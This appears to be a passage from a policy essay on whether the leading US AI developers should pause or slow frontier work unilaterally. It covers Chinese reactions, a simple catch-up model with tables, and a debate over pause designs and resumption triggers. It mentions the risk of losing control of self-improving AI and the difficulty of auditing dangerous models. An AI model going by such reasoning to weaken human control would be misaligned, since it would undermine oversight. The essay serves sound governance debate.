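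Anthropic's figure is for what might happen if the policies the company wants were adopted, not for what it expects without them. In 2026, the lag on most measures was between a third and a half of the lower figure.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why such a lead matters, agreeing that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. A marginally better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

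Chinese strategy may reflect a similar view. Astral Codex Ten describes a plan that some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accept models one to two years behind in the meantime, and try to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. This account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of official policy. If it is right, a pause in frontier training would harm the United States less than rules that discouraged businesses from using AI.

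How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how AI develops. If its effects spread over decades, as electricity's did, a country that falls four months behind has plenty of time to recover. If AI soon starts to improve itself with little human help, whoever leads at that point might gain a permanent advantage. People who expect this have the most to fear from losing the lead. They also have the strongest reason to slow down before AI reaches that point, because the danger of losing control of it would be greatest then.

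### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

*America First* raised the possibility that slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones. In the simple model of catching up, this happens automatically, because the gap shrinks when the leader slows down and the follower then has less to copy.

Suppose a leader four months ahead runs at 70% of its usual speed for a year. By the end, a follower with an independent pace of 0.8 has slowed to 86% of its own usual speed, one with a pace of 0.5 to 77%, and one with a pace of 0.2 to 73%. If the leader stayed at 70%, the most independent follower would overtake it about 22 months after the slowdown began. The other two would never overtake it and would eventually slow to 70% as well.

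A moderate slowdown can slow both countries even if China agrees to nothing, as long as Chinese developers depend considerably on American ones. Parrack's estimate of research speeds implies that they do, with an independent pace of about 0.53, but the estimate is a guess based on uncertain compute figures.

China's government could also spend more on AI once first place was within reach, and its developers could replace some of what they used to copy with their own research. Followers would also not slow down right away, because in the first weeks the gap is still wide and they have nearly as much to copy as before.

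If this dependence is strong, the United States could also slow Chinese developers by stopping distillation and theft, without slowing its own developers. That would satisfy people who mainly want to stay ahead, but it wouldn't address concerns about what the leading developers are building.

### How China has reacted

A slowdown would be much less risky if China slowed down in return, but its first reactions to Amodei's proposal were hostile. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were American policy.

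Chinese researchers quoted in the state newspaper Global Times were also critical. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, even though he accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

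These reactions don't show how China would respond to a slowdown alone. In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. China had good reason to object to those requests whatever it thought of slowing down. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the chip controls, because they protect the lead that makes a slowdown feasible. But the controls also make it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the slowdown as a trick.

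A few signs are more hopeful. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Astral Codex Ten notes that China is also debating whether it can put safety first without losing to America, and suggests that American caution could strengthen those in China who want more caution. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

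This would test China's intentions better than argument can, though it would mean losing some of the lead. But a hotline is a much smaller commitment than a shared limit on training, and by early December China had not publicly offered to slow down.

### Use the lead now or save it?

Some people who expect the leading developers to stop eventually think those developers should keep racing until then. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that companies and countries should stop now whatever others do, and that concerned employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a global pause but, without one, wants the most safety-minded companies to get as far ahead as possible, then pause together shortly before AI becomes superintelligent and spend their joint lead on safety research. They could use extremely capable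 models for that research, and would release the result just before less careful rivals overtook them.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this plan amounts to racing in practice. He argues that under it, people who believe they are the good side should build dangerous technology as fast as possible, and their rivals can use the same reasoning. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes part of Alexander's answer, in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among safety-minded companies second. Alexander accepts that those companies might not agree to pause.

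Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that there may well be no global pause and that the world needs a plan for that case, but still thinks reasonable calls to stop now would do more good than harm even if no pause follows.

Models of a race give some reasons to doubt Alexander's timing. In Gan's model, slowing down mainly in the last stretch made a catastrophe more likely. Companies would also have to recognise the last safe moment and know how far rivals had got in secret.

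In the simple model, a leader that stops briefly takes about four to 14 months to regain half of the lead it lost. It could therefore stop briefly now and still have most of its lead for a later pause. Saving the whole lead makes sense mainly if safety research will be far more productive by then. It may be, since future models could do much of the research, but companies would have to trust those models before knowing how to make them safe.

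### Comparing designs

**Stopping releases** protects the lead best, because research continues while followers see less of it. But because research continues, stopping releases does little about danger inside the company. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) points out that thieves can steal a new method even if its inventor never releases a model that uses it. Westover also compares blocking only dangerous releases to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

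**Capping research compute** slows the frontier without ending the leader's research or its income. On Parrack's assumption, a developer that halved its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed. Such a cap is hard to check from outside because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could help check it.

Stopping every stage of training is a clearer rule, but it uses up the pausing developers' lead fastest. If only pretraining stops, developers can still improve their existing models.

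A leader that works at 70% speed for a year loses 3.6 months of progress, as much as if it stopped completely for 3.6 months and then returned to full speed. The table compares the two cases in the simple model of catching up, with a four-month lead at the start.

| Independent pace | Lead after a year at 70% speed | Smallest lead with a 3.6-month stop | Lead a year after that stop began |
|---|---|---|---|
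| 0.8 | 1.3 months | 0.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.5 | 2.1 months | 1.1 months | 3.0 months |
| 0.2 | 2.6 months | 1.4 months | 3.5 months |

The stop leaves the leader further ahead at the end of the year, because the follower spends most of that year close behind with little to copy. But the lead shrinks more during the year than it does under the cap, and while it is small, a single theft or an unexpectedly good Chinese model could end it. The cap carries less of this risk and is easier to adjust.

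**A set end date** limits how much the leader can lose. The 2023 letter proposed at least six months, which would have been easy to understand and to check. But the safety work may not be finished in time. Opponents also fear that governments would keep extending a pause because ending it had become a political fight. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a world that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, since people would hardly forget about something so useful. A pause that binds only some countries is even less likely to last forever, because progress elsewhere would put pressure on the paused countries to end it.

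**A trigger for resuming** makes the length of the pause depend on events. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its frontier training, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others don't follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving thinks Alexander's objections fail against this kind of pause. It also addresses much of Decker's worry, because the company would give up only part of its position before restarting. But it would suit a group of leading companies better than a single company, because a company that paused alone would start with no lead over its American rivals.

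Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions and intentions, which companies rarely like doing.

Leaders could instead resume when their lead shrinks to a set size. In the simple model, leaders who started four months ahead and resumed once their lead had halved could pause for nine to 11 weeks, whatever the follower's independent pace. But the lead is hard to measure. Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the frontier in July ranged from 1.2 to 5.3 months, so a two-month threshold might have been met before the pause began, or not until many weeks into it. A follower could also hide its best model until it was ahead.

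A third possibility is to resume once the company can show that its next model will be safe. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to show this convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and might approve dangerous work. If they resisted, the pause could outlast the company's lead, so a one-sided pause of this kind would also need a limit based on how close the followers had come.
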